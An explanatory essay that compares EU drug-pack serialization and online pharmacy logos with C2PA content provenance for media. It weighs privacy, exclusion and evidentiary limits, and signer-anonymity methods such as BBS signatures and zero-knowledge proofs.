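INTERPOL coordinates Operation Pangea, a yearly campaign against online sales of illicit medicines. According to INTERPOL's *Global crackdown on illicit pharmaceuticals sees USD 15.5 million in seizures* (2026), authorities in 90 countries and territories seized 6.42 million doses in two weeks of March 2026. They also disrupted about 5,700 websites, social media pages, channels and bots.

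These figures are a poor measure of falsification. They mix fakes with products that no regulator has approved, such as peptides for muscle growth, which traders sell as "research chemicals". A buyer wouldn't expect a pharmacy barcode on these products. Seizures also depend on how hard each country looks. Britain accounted for a third of the doses, which probably reflects its enforcement more than its share of the trade.

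According to Swissmedic's *Illegal imports of medicinal products in 2025* (2026), Swiss officials caught 6,647 illegal imports that year, 17% more than in 2024 but slightly fewer than in 2022. The share of consignments from Western Europe rose from 9% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025. Some traders split large orders into parcels small enough to pass as one person's supply for a month. During a campaign in November 2025, officials checked 2,117 consignments and confiscated about 570 (27%). They had to release more than 500 others of illegal origin because these didn't meet the legal criteria for confiscation.

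The 2011 Directive that introduced the safety features on packs also created an EU logo for the websites of legal online pharmacies. EMA's *Buying medicines online* explains that a genuine logo shows the flag of an EU country, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, so one with the EU flag is a fake. The picture is easy to copy, so the real check, described in EMA's *Staying safe when buying medicines online*, is to click on the logo, which leads to the national authority's website, and look for the seller in the register there. The logo works rather like a signature and a trust list, except that the buyer has to do the checking.

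The logo shows only that the seller is registered, so the European Commission overstates its value in saying that it "guarantees the safety of the products". In the Danish Medicines Agency's *Operation Pangea XVIII* (2026), a head of unit describes illegal sellers who misuse the word "pharmacy" or copy the authorities' logo, and says there is a limit to what the agency can do about sites registered abroad.

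Buyers are not good at telling legitimate online medicine advertisements from illicit ones. Medical Xpress (2024) reports a survey in which consumers correctly recognised 63% of the legitimate advertisements, but only 43% of the illicit ones in Italy and 42% in Spain. At these rates, an Italian who saw 100 of each would accept 63 legitimate advertisements and 57 illicit ones, so nearly half of those they trusted would be illicit. The absence of a label certifying the health ministry's authorisation influenced people's decisions most, but looking for the label wasn't enough to protect them.

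### Keeping fakes out without ending the trade

The European Commission credits the medicines scheme with making it harder to bring illegal products into the legal chain, so that they "stay in the illegal circuit". This modest claim fits how the scheme works. A forger who sells 1,000 copied packs to a wholesaler risks a failed scan at the warehouse or the pharmacy. If he sells them through a website and mails them to customers, nobody scans them. Customers can't check the packs themselves, because the repositories accept queries only from verified users.

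A forger who can sell only outside the licensed supply chain probably earns less. INTERPOL reports that illicit versions of GLP-1 medicines, such as Ozempic, sell online for as little as $10, while Safe Chain paid about $3,300 a bottle for HIV drugs that it could resell to pharmacies. The drugs are different, but pharmacies and insurers pay full price because they believe the goods are genuine, so a forger who loses access to them loses income even if he makes as many fakes as before. Patients who use pharmacies are safer when forgers are shut out. Those who buy from unauthorised websites may notice no change, or may encounter more fakes if forgers concentrate there.

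Nobody can yet say how large these effects are. Before the detailed rules, neither EMA nor the national authorities monitored falsification consistently. EMA counted 30 potential cases from 2011 to 2016, or five a year, compared with roughly two confirmed cases a year since 2019. Part or all of this apparent fall may come from comparing potential cases with confirmed ones.

The Commission says it can't yet assess the effect in detail, partly because of incomplete scanning, false alerts and disputes over data. Scanning should improve and alerts should fall with time, but the lack of common records is more serious. Countries have no standard procedure for confirming a falsification and no central file of cases, so nobody can compare one year or country with another. Even perfect records from pharmacies wouldn't cover the websites, where most of the evidence comes from seizures.

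### The argument from medicines to media

Anyone who holds up drug serialization as a model for media is relying on an argument roughly like this:

1. Genuine goods come from a limited set of known makers.
2. They pass through licensed hands on their way to the user.
3. The people who handle them may refuse goods without a valid mark.
4. Therefore a mark protects the user.

Even for medicines, serialization works only inside the licensed supply chain. A website's customers know who makes a genuine erectile dysfunction drug as well as a pharmacist does. But no licensed business handles the website's parcel, and nobody stops the customer from accepting a strip of pills without a box, so the code on the genuine pack does not protect him. Openly shared media resemble the website much more than the pharmacy.

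More than 3,000 companies hold licences for the medicines in the EU system, but anyone with a phone can take a genuine photograph. WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, argues in *Tomorrow's great digital divide* (2025) that much online content will never have a traceable origin. Millions of people can avoid marking by using open-source AI tools, and a huge number of pictures are older than the technology. Some people want to add a record but can't, because the C2PA standard doesn't work with tools that give users access to the system. C2PA assumes that even if the standard spreads worldwide, many people will be unable or unwilling to use it.

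Device makers could serve as the known makers instead, since a few companies make most phones. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, a feature that lets the iPhone 18 Pro sign photo data at the moment of capture. Gregory (2026) welcomes this in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. He and his colleagues at WITNESS began building their own capture tools about fifteen years ago, after people had dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as false. Signed capture on popular phones would bring media much closer to a limited set of known makers. But unlike a drug company, which knows what is in the box, a phone maker knows only how its camera works and nothing about the scene in front of it.

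The requirement that every handler be licensed is harder to meet for media. A picture can go from one phone to another in an encrypted message and then through a dozen group chats without passing a newsroom or a public platform. Checking it on the way would mean scanning messages on people's own phones. C2PA (2024), in an assessment of the harms its standard could cause, lists such scanning as a possible misuse of the databases that match pictures to their records. Customs officers may open a suspicious parcel, but letting officials open private messages in the same way would do far more damage than most fake pictures do.

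A pharmacist must withhold a pack that fails its check, but nobody can simply refuse unmarked media, because people in a free country can lawfully publish a picture without proving where it came from. Platforms can still rank unmarked pictures lower, and viewers can disbelieve them. At present this would mostly hurt genuine pictures, because a missing mark is weak evidence of fakery until nearly every genuine picture has one.

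C2PA calls this danger "implied falsehood" and rates it high on all five of its scales: severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and impact on vulnerable groups. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, similarly finds that the standard treats a missing step in a file's history as a sign that somebody may have made an untrusted change. The danger can also affect people who use C2PA. The review cites an electoral researcher who described an election observation mission where observers signed their pictures, but their certificates were not on the approved list. The researcher expected the resulting warnings of "unknown" origin to confuse people and make them distrustful.

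### Exposure, exclusion and control

A government or an industry could try to make open media more like the licensed chain by tying each picture to a known person, requiring approved tools and rejecting everything else. The people this is most likely to harm are often those whose pictures matter most.

WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, published in July 2026, works through seven hostile scenarios to show how Content Credentials could help with surveillance. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of them. In one, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it, and enters her name and email address. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Months later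 she films managers confronting workers who are organising, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press-freedom group, but the file contains her name.

A file can identify people without containing a name. Suppose a human-rights organisation signs its ordinary publications openly but leaves its name off footage of war crimes in a region where it is known to work. Both carry the signature of the same uncommon editing tool. Anyone who searches the published records can see that the organisation uses this tool, and can then easily guess who filmed the crimes.

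Checking a picture can leave traces as well. When a reader's tool asks an issuer whether it has revoked a certificate, the server can log the reader's internet address and the time. Tools may skip the query, but skipping it is how Nikon's revoked certificates stayed in use. A tool could instead download a published list of revoked certificates and search it on the reader's own device, so the issuer never learns which certificate the reader checked. The current standard forbids this method, although *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security review of the standard, points out that it protects privacy much better.

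States could exploit the identity features. C2PA warns that some governments may issue digital certificates to all their citizens, and that laws could then require journalists to sign under their own names. WITNESS adds that a country could make registration with a national authority a condition of verified credentials without any change to the standard. Licensing drug companies rarely threatens anyone's freedom, but licensing cameras or reporters could, because the state issuing the licences may well be the subject of the pictures.

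Companies have a less visible kind of control, because they decide which cameras can sign and who gets onto the trust list. The World Privacy Forum found one camera maker that planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, through a separate upgrade licence. It also complained that by July 2025 little was public about who ran the list and its tests. C2PA has since published more, including the list of approved products, and some makers have widened access. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony now lets individual photographers share proof of capture under a paid licence.

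A fee is a much bigger obstacle for a villager with an old phone than for a professional. C2PA gives its highest ratings to the harm to people with older devices or limited internet access, and to the risk of a "two tier trust system" in which audiences believe large media companies and doubt small ones. In a companion list of remedies (C2PA, 2024), it responds that nothing in the standard rules out older devices, but the simple version intended for them was then still "to be developed".

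Most of this evidence consists of forecasts. The WITNESS scenarios are fictional, and C2PA's ratings are the judgment of a working group. The two sources also aren't independent, since WITNESS is a member of C2PA and its earlier research fed into the ratings. But the filmmaker's story is easy to believe, because a careless default setting and a busy user could cause it without anyone intending harm.

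### Optional identity and removable fields

C2PA's first answer to these worries is a guiding principle, reproduced in WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, that the standard must not require the identity of anyone who makes a statement about a file. Since version 2.0, C2PA's own standard fields may not contain explicit personal information. The World Privacy Forum traces this restriction to January 2024, when C2PA removed statements about identified people from the core standard, and reports that a separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, took over that work a month later.

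The principle binds the people who write the standard, but not distributors, employers or parliaments. The filmmaker in the WITNESS scenario was exposed through the separate group's extension. C2PA recommends that a program ask creators for consent and show them what it is about to record, but C2PA has little power to make software companies do so.

The second answer is redaction, which means removing sensitive statements from a manifest after signing. A photographer can delete the location and keep the rest. The manifest then records that something was removed and, usually, what kind of statement it was. Readers should know about the gap, but a hostile government can also learn from it that there was a location worth hiding. Some statements, such as the list of edits, have to stay. An earlier copy of the manifest may also survive in a repository, where someone can find it through a watermark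 or fingerprint.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves a photo's location outside the part of the file that the signature protects, so that a user can remove it without breaking the signature. But anyone else can also change it. The team put a false location into a picture from the phone, and a checking tool on C2PA's approved list displayed the false location without detecting the change. They suggest using additional signatures to distinguish an authorised removal from a forgery.

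### Hiding the signer with cryptography

Cryptographers have a better answer, though most of it isn't in use yet. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) starts with a photographer who documents abuses for a news agency. She wants the public to know that one of the agency's photographers took the picture, but not which one. The agency doesn't want to know either, because a court or a government could force it to identify her.

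Pictures signed with the same certificate visibly share a signer. The Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new certificate for each picture, so viewers can't use the certificates to link two pictures. The issuer can still recognise every certificate it issued. Another benefit is that revoking a certificate affects only one picture.

The agency can use a newer kind of signature, called BBS, to sign a list of facts about the photographer, such as her name and membership. For each picture, she derives a new proof that reveals only the facts she chooses, such as her membership. Neither viewers nor the agency can link the proof to her.

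A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can hide the identifying parts of an ordinary certificate. The photographer signs the picture as usual, and a program then replaces those parts with a proof. The proof shows that nobody has altered the picture, that the certificate was valid when the program ran, and that it traces back to a trusted issuer.

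| Method | Can viewers link two pictures to one signer? | Can the issuer? | Works with the current standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reused certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signature | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Signing works, but today's tools can't check the result |

Paquin has built prototypes of the last two. If they mature, people could verify that a picture came from a known set of makers without learning which one made it, something medicines regulators have never needed.

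However, these methods hide a person only within a group. "One of the agency's photographers" conceals very little if the agency has a single photographer in the city, which is how the organisation in the war-zone scenario gave itself away. Full anonymity also makes dishonest members harder to exclude. If even the agency couldn't tell which photographer had signed a fake, it would struggle to exclude her without replacing everyone's credentials. These methods also don't help witnesses who have no credentials.

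### Closed channels for pictures

Some organisations receive pictures for a specific purpose and can set conditions, so they may be able to recreate the licensed chain on a small scale. How closely they can do so varies:

| Setting | Limited set of known makers? | Accountable hands on the way? | May the receiver refuse unmarked items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency, its own photographers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
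| News agency, eyewitness pictures | No | Only after they arrive | Yes, but it may miss the story |
| Insurer, damage photographed in its own app | Yes, the app | Yes | Yes, it can ask for a new picture |
| Court | No | Only after someone collects the evidence | Rarely |
| Bank, identity documents | Yes, the issuing states | Partly | Yes |

A news agency's own photographers are the best match for a licensed supply chain, because the agency knows them, can choose their cameras and can insist on signed files. During the 2024 US elections, Agence France-Presse (AFP) tested a system that combined signed C2PA records with a watermark, so that people could verify its photographs wherever they appeared online, according to CEPIC's *AFP successfully tests a new technology* (2025). AFP called the test a success, but it was a proof of concept, and the agency planned to develop it further with camera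 makers, software companies and news distributors. That plan was sensible because AFP's control ends when a customer publishes the picture.

Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* describes a demonstration by CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union that followed video from camera to viewer. A Sony camera signed the footage, the editing program preserved the record, the broadcaster added its own signature at publication, and a special player checked the result. It worked because the broadcasters chose every tool in the chain. Other organisations are not as far along. IPTC (2026) wrote in July that media organisations around the world were "exploring" Content Credentials. Tools for individual photographers are also limited. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covered only still images in December 2026.

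Breaking news depends on eyewitness pictures, which come from outside the licensed supply chain. The World Privacy Forum mentions a media company that announced a process for verifying videos with Content Credentials, then had to correct a "verified" video because a social media user had misleadingly edited in parts of an older one. The credential accurately recorded the company's verdict, but the verdict was wrong. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) from CITP, a policy centre at Princeton, advises newsrooms not to treat such tools as definitive classifiers of "real" or "fake".

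An insurer could require customers to photograph damage in its own app, which would sign the picture and send it straight to the company. Customers whose phones can't run the app could ask for a visit from an assessor, so the insurer could refuse unsigned pictures without refusing the claim. This would stop people from submitting AI-generated pictures of dents, but it wouldn't show whether a real dent came from last week's accident or from one three years ago.

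Courts can't limit evidence to a closed supply chain, because it comes from whoever happened to be there. WITNESS fears that courts might dismiss recordings of human-rights violations because they lack cryptographic metadata. Signed files have problems too, because evidence may have to last for years. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project that passed its checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file was unchanged. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A trusted time-stamp is supposed to prevent such failures, so the picture presumably had none that the tools would accept. The team also found that someone can replace a file's time-stamp without detection, which is particularly bad in a trial that depends on when something happened.

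A study of versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA standard concludes that nobody should yet rely on it for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the study's suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

Banks that check identity documents look more promising, since only states issue passports and a bank may refuse to open an account. But a signed photograph of a document shows only that a camera photographed it, not that the document is genuine. According to the World Privacy Forum, researchers have used C2PA to sign forged content that included pictures of driving licences and credit card numbers. One of the standard's main drafters replied that most such tests revealed flaws in particular products and not in the standard. That distinction wouldn't help a bank that had accepted the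 forgery. A mark on the document itself is more useful to a bank. Many passports already have a chip with data signed by the issuing state, which the bank can check much as a pharmacist checks a pack.
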